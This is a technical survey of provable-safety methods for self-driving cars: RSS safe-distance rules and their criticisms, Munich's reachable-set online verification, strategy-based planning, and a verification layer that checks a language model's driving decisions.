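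When two cars drive toward each other in one lane, neither is following the other, so both have to brake. The safe distance is the sum of the distances they travel while responding and braking to a stop. A car on its proper side is allowed to brake more gently than one driving the wrong way.

### Cars side by side

Sideways motion needs a separate rule, partly because no moving car holds a perfectly straight line. RSS ignores small wobbles and requires a minimum gap, μ, to remain at the end of the worst case. In that case, each car accelerates toward the other at up to a during the response time, then brakes sideways at no less than b until it has stopped drifting. A car already drifting toward its neighbor at speed w uses up

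w·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (w + a·ρ)²/(2·b)

and the safe lateral distance is this amount for both cars, plus μ.

The limit on sideways acceleration, a, is the assumption that removes the hostile swerve from the adversary set, and its value determines whether cars can drive side by side at all. Suppose, again for illustration, that two cars are not drifting and have a response time of 1 second. If a is 0.2 m/s² and b is 0.8 m/s², each car can move up to 12.5 centimeters toward the other, so they need a gap of 25 centimeters plus μ. If a and b are both 4 m/s², each can move up to 4 meters, so they need 8 meters plus μ, which is more than two lanes. Two cars 1.7 meters apart could therefore stay alongside each other indefinitely under the first pair of values, but would already be too close under the second.

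Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. RSS calls a situation dangerous when both distances are unsafe, and what each car must do depends on which distance became unsafe last. When one car is directly behind another, they are always too close sideways, so the situation becomes dangerous when the lengthwise gap gets too short, and the rear car must brake. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate beyond a_accel. After that, it must brake at a_min,brake or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than a_max,brake.

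Under RSS, cars driving alongside each other are always too close lengthwise, so danger begins when they drift toward each other, and both must then stop drifting. The same rule covers the reckless cut-in. If a driver moves into the ego vehicle's lane from just ahead, the ego vehicle is already going straight, and its basic duty is only to avoid steering toward the other car. The driver cutting in must stop moving sideways. If that driver doesn't and the cars collide, that driver is responsible, even if the ego vehicle's front bumper hit the other car's rear.

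Where routes cross, the distances depend on who has priority. A car on the main road may drive normally as long as the car on the side road could still stop before entering. But a driver with priority must still brake, if there is enough room, for someone already in the way, such as a car that has run a red light and is stuck in the junction. Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) illustrates the same idea with a driver who has right of way at a clear intersection but keeps a foot over the brake pedal, and has to use it when someone fails to yield.

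RSS applies the same method to pedestrians with different parameters. For a person standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of half a second and 2 m/s² of acceleration and braking, which gives a protective circle with a radius of 50 centimeters. Someone waiting on the sidewalk at a red pedestrian light has no protective circle in the road, and the car may pass at normal speed. If that person steps out while the car still has a safe distance, the car must brake. If they step out later and the car hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS.

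### Why following the rules prevents crashes

The proof that these rules prevent crashes is an induction over time. It starts at a moment when the situation is not dangerous. The two cars cannot crash without first becoming dangerously close. If they do become dangerously close, both carry out the proper response from that moment. The safe distances are defined as exactly the room this response takes, so the cars do not collide during it. The response ends with the distance safe again or the cars no longer getting closer. The argument then repeats from the next moment when the situation is not dangerous.

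Responsibility-sensitive safety deals with butterfly effects, at least among cars that obey its rules. The ego vehicle only has to check that its distances from other cars are safe now, or that it is responding properly, so it doesn't need to search for distant consequences of a lane change.

The argument considers two cars at a time, so in traffic with many cars, duties toward different neighbors could conflict, as the safe commands could in Stanford's multi-car filter. RSS defines the duties so that they don't conflict, and even a boxed-in car always has a permitted action. Each car ahead puts an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies them all. The ego vehicle must also not drift toward a neighbor on either side, and it can satisfy both duties by going straight.

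Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this arrangement is fragile. If a designer added a duty to speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind, a car with a braking vehicle ahead and a fast one behind would have to brake and accelerate at once. The check would then have to consider all the vehicles together, and the proof would no longer work. This is part of the reason RSS puts the duty to avoid a rear-end collision on the rear car alone.

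### When someone else breaks the rules

Without Rule 5, a car could detect a reckless driver merging into its side, hold its lane, and still be blameless under RSS. Rule 5 is the part of RSS that matters most for defensive overreaction, because it determines how much the ego vehicle must do to compensate for other people's mistakes.

The duty arises only when the situation is dangerous and the other road user has failed to respond properly. The ego vehicle then makes what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a naive prediction, which assumes that the other car will keep its present acceleration or, if it is slowing, will keep slowing until it stops. An evasive maneuver is a plan for the next few seconds that avoids the other car if this prediction holds and ends the dangerous situation.

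The ego vehicle must perform an evasive maneuver only if one exists within certain limits. When the maneuver begins, it must respect the ego vehicle's duties toward every other road user. For example, a car with another road user close on its left may not steer left to escape a threat from the right. Throughout the maneuver, sideways acceleration must stay within a, braking within a_max,brake and forward acceleration within a_accel. In RSS, a maneuver that meets these conditions is "legal", a term that refers to RSS's own limits and not the traffic code. Shashua (2017) explains in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* that the car may cross a solid line to escape a collision.

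Stanford's X1 car swerved because of what a neighboring car could have done. Under RSS, a neighbor that stays in its lane has not broken any duty, so the ego vehicle does not have to take evasive action, however badly that neighbor could behave in principle. When a neighbor does break a duty, the ego vehicle responds to what that car is doing at the time instead of the worst it could do next, and the acceleration limits rule out a violent swerve like X1's.

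Each of these restraints has a drawback. A neighbor who starts to drift has the whole response time to correct it before being in breach, and the ego vehicle may lose that time. The naive prediction can also be too optimistic, like the straight-line prediction that led to a crash in Stanford's simulation. RSS's prediction is somewhat better because it includes the other car's current acceleration, but it would fail in the same way if the other driver turned more and more sharply.

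The limit on sideways acceleration is probably the most serious restriction. A low limit lets cars drive close together, but it also restricts how fast the ego vehicle may move out of the way. At 0.2 m/s², it can shift only 40 centimeters in two seconds. A higher limit for the ego vehicle would give it more room to swerve, but other cars that rely on RSS would then have to leave it more space. Without a higher limit, the ego vehicle has to rely mostly on braking to avoid a collision.

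For braking, the definitions are weaker than the wording of rule 5, which refers to not causing another accident. They require the ego vehicle to respect its duties toward others, and its only duty toward the car behind is not to brake harder than a_max,brake. If that driver is following too closely, the ego vehicle may brake hard to avoid a reckless merge and get hit from behind. This would still be a second accident, although RSS would hold the tailgater responsible. Weast (2020), who worked at Intel, Mobileye's parent company, relies on a similar assumption in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, arguing that braking for an object that isn't there is uncomfortable but won't cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance.

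The boxed-in car may have no permitted maneuver that avoids a driver who keeps coming, and RSS then requires only the basic response. The car may not choose a mild collision to avoid a severe one. Shashua argues that judgments of severity are subjective and can miss something decisive, such as a baby in the back seat of the car that seemed better to hit. He adds that if society wanted to allow such trades, a principle of "blame transitivity" could assign blame for the whole chain of collisions to whoever started it, but Mobileye left this out. Leung and colleagues, by contrast, suggested that their own filter should choose the mildest crash.

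### What the machine-checked proofs cover

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors wrote their proofs by hand. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked part of the argument with KeYmaera X, a theorem-proving program for systems that combine a computer's discrete decisions with continuous motion. They modeled RSS as a loop. If the distance is safe, both cars may choose any acceleration within their limits. Otherwise, they must carry out the proper response. The cars then move according to the laws of motion, and the loop repeats any number of times.

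To prove that no collision can occur on any pass, Strauss and Mitsch needed a statement that remains true throughout. For a following car, the statement is that if both cars braked now, the rear one at its minimum rate and the front one at its maximum, the rear car would stop behind the front one. They proved safety for cars traveling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other. They also proved that, under RSS's assumptions, the distances it requires are as small as they can be, because with any shorter gap some permitted behavior ends in a crash.

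Strauss and Mitsch left the rules for sideways motion to future work. A car has to stop before it can reverse, but it can change its sideways direction without stopping, so the proofs do not transfer easily. They also assume that a car brakes at whatever rate its controller chooses, which ignores possible loss of tire grip.

They also turned the verified model into running code, with monitors that raise an alarm when behavior departs from the model. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have started to brake, and the monitor detected the error before the cars collided. Engineers can use such a monitor to learn when a proof no longer applies to the car they have built, although by then it may be too late to avoid a crash.

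### When an assumption fails

The proof covers the ego vehicle only while the assumptions hold, and many situations on the road can violate them. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) is the most thorough study of these violations. The study was not hostile to RSS, since Intel funded it and Weast was a co-author.

They found that the formula itself can allow too small a gap. It compares where the two cars come to rest, which is enough if the follower brakes more gently than the car in front. If the follower brakes harder, the cars can collide before they stop, even though their calculated stopping points are in the right order. Suppose the ego vehicle is doing 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while a truck ahead is doing 20 m/s and can brake at only 4 m/s². With response time left out, the formula requires a gap of 6.25 meters. But the ego vehicle gains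 12.5 meters on the truck before their speeds match, so it hits the truck while both are still moving. The original proof and the machine-checked one both avoid this case by assuming that a_min,brake is smaller than a_max,brake. Koopman and his co-authors added a second formula to cover it.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the true braking limits. Grip depends on the tires and the patch of road under them. A downhill slope makes braking less effective, and a bend leaves less grip for it. The driver in front may have fitted better brakes or stickier tires, or may hit a fallen boulder and stop faster than any brakes would allow. The front car might brake on a track that traffic has cleared of snow while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice. Koopman and colleagues conclude that any fixed limit on braking may hold most of the time but not always.

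Choosing braking assumptions that cover every case would bring back the worst-case problem. For two cars traveling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the required gap is about 40 meters if the front car can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²) and the follower can count on at least 0.6 g. If the follower is on ice and can count on only 0.05 g, the gap grows to 695 meters, and if the front car might also stop instantly, it is 727 meters. Other drivers would not tolerate a car that kept such a distance on a warm, dry day.

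Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into many small regions, which they call micro-operational design domains. One might cover flat, dry pavement and another hills with patches of ice. RSS provides a proof for each region using that region's limits, and the car switches between them as conditions change. Prior expectations can guide the switching. Near-freezing weather before a bridge is a reason to allow for unseen ice, and a ball rolling into the street is a reason to expect a child. This moves the uncertainty to whether the car has picked the right region. That seems an improvement, because engineers can test each region's worst case on a track, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as the car's judgment of the road surface.

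Weast defends RSS by arguing that a car that had to guarantee it would never hit the one in front would have to assume that every vehicle ahead can brake like a race car. If a vehicle does brake harder than the limit RSS assumes, Weast says, rule 5 applies and the ego vehicle must do more than its basic response.

In the worked example, the ego vehicle is 103 meters behind a car that it assumes will brake at no more than 8 m/s², but the front car brakes at 10 m/s². If the ego vehicle then brakes at only the promised 4 m/s², it hits the stopped car at about 34 km/h. If it can brake at 8 m/s², which rule 5 would require, it stops with more than 50 meters to spare. The backstop works well against an unusually hard-braking driver because the ego vehicle can brake much harder than it promised. It works poorly when the road is unexpectedly slippery, since on ice the vehicle has no such reserve.

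### Delays and disputed blame

Delays in sensing and computing complicate both the safe distance and the assignment of blame. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) at the University of Pennsylvania rewrote the rules for a straight road in precise logical terms. They found that the original paper allows time for a car to respond to danger but assumes that it knows the other car's position and speed instantly. Because the safe distance contains no slack, cars that rely on outdated measurements can crash while following every rule. In the worked example, each additional tenth of a second before braking requires almost 5 meters more following distance.

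Including the sensing delay in the response time seems to correct the following distance, as long as the delay has a known upper limit. Assigning blame is harder because RSS bases each car's duties on which distance became unsafe last, and two cars with different delays may disagree about when that happened. After a sideswipe, each car's record could show that the other was supposed to give way. Roohi and colleagues could not establish that every crash would have at least one responsible party once delays are included, and left this as an open problem for verification researchers.

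A car's response time can also change during a trip. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) considers cars that send some of their planning to a roadside or cloud computer, which saves energy on board but adds a variable wireless delay. The paper adds a "guarded" state between safe and dangerous, in which the gap is too short for the slow remote planner but long enough for the car to switch to its own computer and respond. In this state, the car gets its onboard planner ready and switches to it if the gap shrinks further. The researchers tested the method in simulation and on a real car. The method uses RSS as a live measure of how much delay the car can tolerate, which avoids the dispute over blame.

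### Avoiding blame and avoiding crashes

A broader objection is that RSS has the wrong goal, because passengers care more about arriving unhurt than about not being at fault. The theorem that a car following the rules is never responsible for a crash is true almost by definition, since RSS defines the responsible party as the one who broke the rules. Roohi and colleagues observe that a policy that prevented nothing would also never blame anyone. The substance of RSS is in its other theorem, that there are no crashes if everyone follows the rules, but not all human drivers follow them.

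Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, replied that early critics had misunderstood RSS as a way to make manufacturers immune to liability. Shashua wrote that human judgment includes "avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame", and that RSS would hold a car at fault for driving into someone who was blocking its way at a green light. Rule 5 supports this reply, within the limits already described. But liability is still part of the interest in RSS. Hasuo, who is sympathetic to RSS, argues that a clear boundary of responsibility would remove a major obstacle for companies, which currently face unpredictable claims.

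Shashua also challenged critics to find an accident where RSS assigns blame differently from common sense. Mobileye had looked for one in a study by the US road-safety regulator, which sorted 99.4% of 6 million crashes into 37 scenarios, and found that RSS assigned blame as common sense would in all 37. This is evidence that the model is sound in Mobileye's sense of agreeing with human judgment, but it does not show how many of those crashes a car following RSS would have avoided.

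Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated several RSS rules into deontic logic, a formal system for reasoning about obligations. They concluded that RSS permits cars to facilitate accidents between others, which seems to conflict with common sense. RSS checks the ego vehicle against one neighbor at a time, so it gives the ego vehicle no duty concerning a collision between two other cars. Yet a driver who brakes repeatedly for no reason may cause the car behind to brake too, and a third car to run into that one. In their logic, a car that could refrain from bringing about such a crash, but chooses not to, has brought it about.

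Mobileye could correctly answer that the third car should have kept its distance, and that if everyone did so there would be no crash to facilitate, but this again relies on everyone obeying the rules. Shashua's example of a butterfly effect is an aggressive merge that makes the car behind brake, swerve into another lane and hit someone. The driver who merged might escape blame, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is not clear whether a car that responded improperly is to blame for a collision between two others. The pairwise checks that make the proof possible also leave this gap, and closing it would mean considering several cars together, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately avoided.

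### How Mobileye uses RSS

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a separate driving policy chooses the route and decides when to overtake, and RSS checks the policy's commands. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which an ordinary planner drives the car until the RSS condition fails. A simple controller then carries out the proper response and hands back control once the condition holds again with some margin. This is much like Stanford's switching filter, with a formula in place of a table of 10 million points. It shares that filter's weakness of intervening abruptly, so a good planner will keep its distance and seldom trigger the response.

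Koopman and his co-authors reported in 2019 that Intel and Mobileye were using RSS in their test fleet of fully automated vehicles. In 2026, Mobileye's *AV Safety* page still listed RSS among the company's technologies. Mobileye (2026) announced in May that the certification body TÜV SÜD had formally recommended its safety management system for Level 4 vehicles, which need no human backup but drive themselves only under specified conditions. By September, according to Mobileye (2026), its Mobileye Drive system accounted for more than 60% of the valid Level 4 test permits in Germany. The recommendation concerns how the company manages safety, and the permits allow testing, so neither is evidence that other drivers will stay within the limits RSS assumes.

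## Munich's legal safety: everything the traffic rules allow

Responsibility-sensitive safety describes other drivers with a few limits, such as a maximum braking rate. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) instead calculated everywhere each road user could go, then used traffic law to exclude some of those positions. The ego vehicle's plan must remain safe under every lawful action, including unexpected lane changes and emergency stops. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) call this guarantee legal safety, meaning that the ego vehicle never causes an accident, even though others may do anything the traffic rules permit.

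The method checks each plan while the car is driving. Althoff and Dolan (2014) described an early version in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* and tried it on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. They verified plans on the road because every traffic situation is different. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff count about 10⁸² distinct situations with ten neighbors, five lanes and 20 possible values for each variable, far too many to test in advance.

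### Where a lawful road user could be

The calculation starts from a model of how a road user moves, ẋ = f(x, u), where x is the state and u is the input, such as acceleration. The reachable set at time r is

R(r) = {χ(r, x(0), u(·)) | x(0) ∈ X₀, with x(t) ∈ X and u(t) ∈ U for all t from 0 to r}

Here χ is the state the road user reaches at time r after starting from x(0) and applying the inputs u(·). X₀ contains every present state that fits the measurements, given the sensors' errors. X contains the allowed states and U the allowed inputs. This is the forward reachable set again, but the limits on motion now exclude unlawful behavior as well as impossible behavior.

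The occupancy set, O(t) = occ(R(t)), is all the ground that the road user's body could cover at time t, and the ego vehicle's occupancy must never overlap it. To compute these sets quickly, the group uses simplified models that, according to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), allow more movement than real road users are capable of. The computed area therefore contains the true one.

The framework paper by Pek and colleagues lists four assumptions about vehicles:

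| Assumption | What it removes from the set |
|---|---|
| Acceleration in any direction stays below a limit | Motions too violent for the vehicle |
| No driving backward in a lane | Positions behind the point where the vehicle could stop |
| No speeding up beyond a chosen top speed | Positions that only a speeding driver could reach |
| No changing into a lane with the opposite direction of travel | Head-on encounters in the ego vehicle's lane |

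Suppose a car is traveling at the speed limit of 50 km/h and can accelerate or brake at 5 m/s². If that acceleration limit were the only constraint, the car could be anywhere on a 125-meter stretch of its lane after five seconds. The bans on reversing and speeding shorten the stretch to 50 meters. The lane rule matters even more on a two-way street, because without it the car could move 10 meters sideways in two seconds and block oncoming traffic.

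These rules shrink the occupancy sets less for cars traveling in the same direction. A driver in the next lane may lawfully change lanes, so that car's occupancy set soon spreads across the ego vehicle's lane too. Like RSS, Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* ignores cars behind the ego vehicle as long as the ego vehicle stays in its lane.

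The acceleration limit is not a traffic rule, and the guarantee depends heavily on its value. In their tests on a real car, Pek and Althoff used 5 m/s² for other vehicles, although a car on dry road can brake much harder. With this limit and their other settings, a car following another at 50 km/h needs a gap of about 9 meters, but it needs about 16 meters if the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s². For pedestrians they used 0.6 m/s², while Mobileye's example uses 2 m/s². Someone starting from rest covers 1.2 meters in two seconds at the lower rate and 4 meters at the higher one, so a child who dashes into the road may leave the predicted set. Legal safety still needs reasonable-behavior assumptions like those in RSS, in addition to the traffic code.

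### Dropping an assumption for one violator

The group handles lawbreakers mainly by treating each road user separately. The ego vehicle initially assumes that every road user obeys every rule. When it observes one breaking a rule, it drops that assumption for that road user alone and recomputes the occupancy set.

Suppose the car in the example is doing 16 m/s (58 km/h) instead of 50 km/h. Because it is already over the limit, the prediction drops the speed cap and accounts for further acceleration. The car could travel about 70 meters within three seconds, compared with 42 if it stayed at the limit. The ego vehicle has to leave more room for the speeding car, but its predictions for everyone else stay the same.

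The adversary set therefore widens only where evidence justifies it. RSS also adjusts its prediction only after a breach, but it then predicts that the offender will roughly continue its present motion, whereas the Munich method guards against everything the offender could still do under the remaining assumptions.

### The verification cycle

An ordinary motion planner first proposes an intended trajectory, usually based on a simple forecast such as everyone keeping their speed. A safety layer between the planner and the controller then carries out four steps, and repeats them in every planning cycle:

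1. **Predict.** It computes the occupancy set of each road user over the next few seconds.
2. **Plan an escape.** It keeps the opening part of the intended trajectory and attaches a fail-safe trajectory that leads to a safe state.
3. **Check for overlap.** It compares the combined path with all the occupancy sets, allowing for sensor noise and for the car not following its path exactly.
4. **Execute or fall back.** If the path passes, the car may follow it. Otherwise, the car continues on the last path that passed, including its fail-safe part.

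The fail-safe part begins as late as possible. Pek and Althoff use the term "time-to-react" for the last moment at which the car can still escape. The planner uses braking if that is enough, and otherwise looks for a swerve into an adjacent lane. A swerve can start later than braking. In the example with a 9-meter braking gap, a car with a free lane beside it would need only about 4 meters, provided it can accelerate sideways at 8 m/s².

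The escape must also end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, which Pek and Althoff call an invariably safe state. Otherwise, the car could complete its escape safely and crash a moment later. Standing still in a suitable place qualifies, as does following another car at a distance that allows for that car's emergency braking.

The safety argument is an induction over planning cycles. The car starts at a standstill and may move only when it has a verified path. In each later cycle, it either finds a new verified path or follows the old one to safety. The old path remains valid as long as other road users stay within their predicted sets, because the car has already checked the path against those sets.

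The safety layer can therefore supervise an unverified planner, including a machine-learned one. The car also stores its current fail-safe trajectory in a separate memory, so it can still follow that trajectory if the main computer fails.

A swerve in this stored plan is usually only a precaution. The car keeps driving normally as long as it can find a new escape maneuver in each cycle, and it never uses most of these maneuvers.

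### Why the escape has to be short

Even lawful occupancy sets grow quickly. In the 50 km/h example, the stretch of lane where the other car could be is 2.5 meters long after one second, 10 meters after two and 50 meters after five. A fail-safe trajectory must reach its safe state before these sets block the road. According to TUM, the software looks three to six seconds ahead.

Because the check covers only the opening stretch and the escape, a lane change that would fail if checked over ten seconds may pass for its first half-second, if an escape exists after that. By then, the car has measured everyone's position again, and the reachable sets start growing from the new measurements. The car may therefore be able to verify a maneuver piece by piece that it could not have verified at the outset.

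Gentler braking is more comfortable, but it takes longer and so requires a longer prediction, as Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer point out in work at Karlsruhe that builds on the Munich predictions. From 9 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² takes 2.25 seconds. Braking at 2 m/s² would take twice as long, and another car could gain four times as much distance by accelerating in that time. A car that requires comfortable escapes will reject more plans, so it may have to use those escapes more often. Orzechowski and colleagues chose 4 m/s² as a compromise.

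### Tests on a BMW and in recorded traffic

Pek and colleagues' framework paper demonstrated the cycle in two simulated scenes. On a highway, the ego vehicle was traveling at 23 m/s when a slower car about 8 meters ahead in the next lane could have moved into its lane. The fail-safe trajectory led onto the shoulder. In a city scene recorded by BMW, a pedestrian about 20 meters away crossed against a red light as the ego vehicle approached at 13.8 m/s, and the fail-safe trajectory again avoided a collision. The whole calculation took 16 milliseconds in the highway scene and 14 in the city scene.

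Pek and Althoff then made 127 test drives with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they installed a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. When it accelerated toward a foam car, the safety layer stopped the BMW just in front of the obstacle. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, a simulated pedestrian stepped out at the last moment when swerving could still work. The BMW moved into the next lane with a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s², the highest in any of the drives. These trials show that a real car can follow the emergency paths, but nobody was driving or walking unpredictably around it.

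The 2020 study by Pek and colleagues used critical city situations recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner did not account for other road users. In TUM's account, Althoff said the safety module did not make the car drive worse. Pek and Althoff provided more useful evidence on that point by measuring how often the method would have interfered with a human driver.

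They recorded four drives along a 17-kilometer route between Munich and Unterschleißheim during afternoon commuter traffic, then ran the check on the recordings. On the drive with the most interventions, the method failed to verify the driver's current action in 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.64%. Pek and Althoff examined each case by hand. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Why the check failed | Failed checks | Intervention justified? |
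|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Information about the surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| The prediction lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The software that plans escapes failed | 14 | No |
| A vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | No |

The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not have noticed it immediately. This suggests the method can be compatible with ordinary driving, although the driver had right of way on most of the route. A replay also can't show how the driver behind would have reacted to the braking.

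Most of the needless interventions happened because the prediction included too few traffic rules. When the BMW turned right, for example, the prediction allowed an oncoming car to turn left across its path, although that driver had to give way. Adding the right-of-way rule would prevent this needless intervention, but the BMW's safety would then depend on the other driver yielding.

Pek's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, also reports a user study of adaptive cruise control, which maintains a car's distance from the vehicle ahead. Participants felt significantly safer and more comfortable with the safety layer. This is some evidence that the added caution need not annoy passengers, at least when the car is only following another.

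### Road users the car cannot see

The cycle described so far predicts only the road users that the sensors have detected. Orzechowski and colleagues extended it to vehicles hidden behind buildings, parked trucks or other traffic. Their method places an imaginary vehicle wherever the edge of the visible area crosses a relevant lane. The vehicle could be anywhere along that edge, at any speed from zero to 110% of the limit, with a heading up to 22.5 degrees off the lane's. The occupancy set must cover all these possibilities.

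To limit the number of imaginary vehicles, the method ignores lanes that neither cross nor join the ego vehicle's route, lanes whose traffic has to give way, and the area behind the ego vehicle in its own lane.

In one simulation, a container blocked the view of a main road until the ego vehicle was about 2 meters from joining it. Without imaginary vehicles to represent hidden traffic, the ego vehicle approached at 9 m/s (32 km/h), saw a car after 2.1 seconds and braked too late to avoid a crash unless the other driver reacted. With them, it slowed to about 2.4 m/s (9 km/h) before it could see far enough, so it could then continue if the road was clear or stop if a car was coming. This is much slower, but a careful human driver would also creep forward at such a junction.

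Part of the slowdown was unnecessary. In another scene, a passing car temporarily hid a lane that the ego vehicle had already partly seen. The method did not store the earlier observation, so it allowed for a hidden vehicle anywhere along the new edge of the visible area. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest recording which areas were recently empty, which would shrink the set computed for the imaginary vehicle without weakening the guarantee.

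The experiments covered only vehicles, but the same reasoning applies to pedestrians and could restrict the car much more. If someone could step out from behind a van 5 meters ahead, a car that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² would have to stay below about 25 km/h to stop in time. On a street lined with parked vans, it might have to stay below that speed for the whole block. The designer could exclude hidden pedestrians by assuming they will give way to cars, but then the car would ignore a danger that careful drivers slow down for.

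Dropping assumptions for individual violators also leaves a gap when road users are hidden, because the ego vehicle cannot observe that someone behind a container is speeding. The 110% allowance has to cover that possibility in advance, and a driver going much faster would be outside the adversary set until they appeared.

### When the evidence comes too late

Pek and Althoff criticize RSS for assuming that others follow common-sense rules when they may not. The same criticism applies to legal safety, because people routinely break traffic rules. The BMW's driver was too close to the vehicle ahead in 26 checks on a single drive. If someone breaks a rule and a crash follows, Pek and Althoff say, the ego vehicle's makers can at least prove that the other person was at fault, but as with RSS, this doesn't protect the passengers.

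Dropping assumptions for violators is supposed to close part of this gap. How well it works depends on how long the violation is visible before it becomes dangerous. A speeding driver or a distant wrong-way driver gives the ego vehicle time to compute a larger set and find a new escape, but a sudden violation may not. For instance, if two cars approach each other, each at 50 km/h, and one crosses the center line when they are 30 meters apart, they will meet in about 1.1 seconds.

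The induction also stops working at that moment. The ego vehicle checked its stored escape against a set in which the oncoming car stayed on its own side. Once the oncoming car leaves that set, the stored escape may lead straight into that car. The ego vehicle can search for a new escape using the wider set, and may well find one, but none is guaranteed to exist. To guarantee an escape from every sudden violation, the ego vehicle would have to allow for all of them beforehand, which would bring back the worst-case problem.

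### Planning a strategy instead of a path

Another objection is that the Munich check does not account for the ego vehicle's ability to see what another road user actually does and respond. Like any check against forward reachable sets, it requires a single path that avoids everything that person might do. Stanford's backward reachable set accounts for such responses by solving a game. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (Da, 2022) keeps the forward sets but replaces the single path with a strategy that assigns a path to each possible future.

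Da, who works at the self-driving company QCraft, illustrates the difference with a slow car in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road. The ego vehicle is trying to pass on the left. The slow car might stay where it is or move left, so within a few seconds its reachable set covers both lanes and there is no single path around it. A human driver knows that the car can't block both lanes at once, so there will be room in whichever lane it doesn't take.

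A strategy has to meet two requirements. First, it can't depend on information the car doesn't have yet. If two futures look identical up to time t − δ, where δ is the sensing delay, the car must do the same thing in both up to time t. Second, in every future, the chosen path must avoid a collision with what others do in that future, but it doesn't have to avoid what they might have done in another.

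These requirements are enough to prove safety. At each moment, the paths for all futures that match what the car has observed are still the same, so the car can follow any of them. One of these futures is the one that will actually happen, so the car always follows the collision-free path for that future, even before it can tell which future it is.

Da's planner represents the strategy as a tree that branches shortly after the possible futures diverge. In simulation, Da compared it with a planner that had to find a single path around all the reachable sets, using 100 variations of each scene:

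| Scene | Measure | Single path | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking a car at 1 m/s | Completed the overtake | 0% | 100% |
| Crossing an uncontrolled intersection | Went before the other car | 11.6% | 35.6% |
| Oncoming car turning left | Went before the other car | 33.8% | 57.4% |
| Merging into dense traffic | Merged before the fourth car had passed | 30% | 88% |
| Merging into dense traffic | Collided | 16% | 5% |

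Neither planner collided in the first three scenes. In the merging scene, some of the scripted cars trapped the ego vehicle, with one braking ahead while another closed in from behind.

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage over the Munich method, which checks only a short stretch of the intended trajectory and the fail-safe maneuver that follows it. Da objects that a short horizon makes a planner brittle, because its behavior depends on the horizon the designer chooses. The criticism is fair, but the experiments did not test a planner with short fail-safe trajectories. The overtaking scene also assumed that no other vehicle would change lanes just as the ego vehicle was about to pass, a move Da counts as malicious. Da's strategy removes caution that comes from ignoring future observations, but it still needs a reasonable-behavior assumption.

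A car can't use a strategy if its sensors fail, because it can't tell which branch to follow. It can still follow a fail-safe trajectory without sensor data, because it has already checked that trajectory against every lawful future. Da accepts that a car needs such a fallback but points out that a path safe in every future may not exist. Requiring a fail-safe trajectory at all times protects against sensor failure but rules out maneuvers such as the overtake.

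### Checking a language model's decisions

The Munich safety layer does not depend on how the planner works, so it can also check decisions by a large language model, which may misjudge distances or invent facts. In *SANDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) give the model a written description of the traffic and ask it to rank three combinations of actions, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane". They translate each combination into a logical formula, in which "accelerate", for example, means that acceleration stays above 0.2 m/s² throughout.

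The software then computes every state the ego vehicle could reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding the other road users' predicted areas. If no such state remains at some point, the car cannot carry out the action safely, and the software tries the next one on the list. If all three fail, the car uses its fail-safe trajectory.

In one scene, the car was approaching traffic lights and the user had asked it to "drive faster". OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked accelerating into the right-hand lane first. The check rejected this because no collision-free states were left after 2.4 seconds, and it rejected the second choice too. The third choice, slowing down in the same lane, avoided a collision but broke the rules on the car's own driving. The car was going too fast to restore a safe following distance without braking abruptly, so it used its fail-safe stop.

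In a highway simulator, Lin and colleagues also compared several versions with DiLu, an earlier system in which a language model drives using remembered experience. The table gives the results for the setting in which DiLu crashed most often, with 30 runs per version. "Lawful set" means the check covered everything other drivers could lawfully do. "Likely path" means it assumed they would keep their speed. "Own rules" means the check also required the ego vehicle to keep its distance, obey the speed limit and not brake hard without reason.

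| Version | Runs without a collision | Mean distance in those runs | Time in fail-safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 94.8 m | n/a |
| Likely path | 73.3% | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| Likely path, own rules | 96.7% | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| Lawful set | 100% | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| Lawful set, own rules | 100% | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

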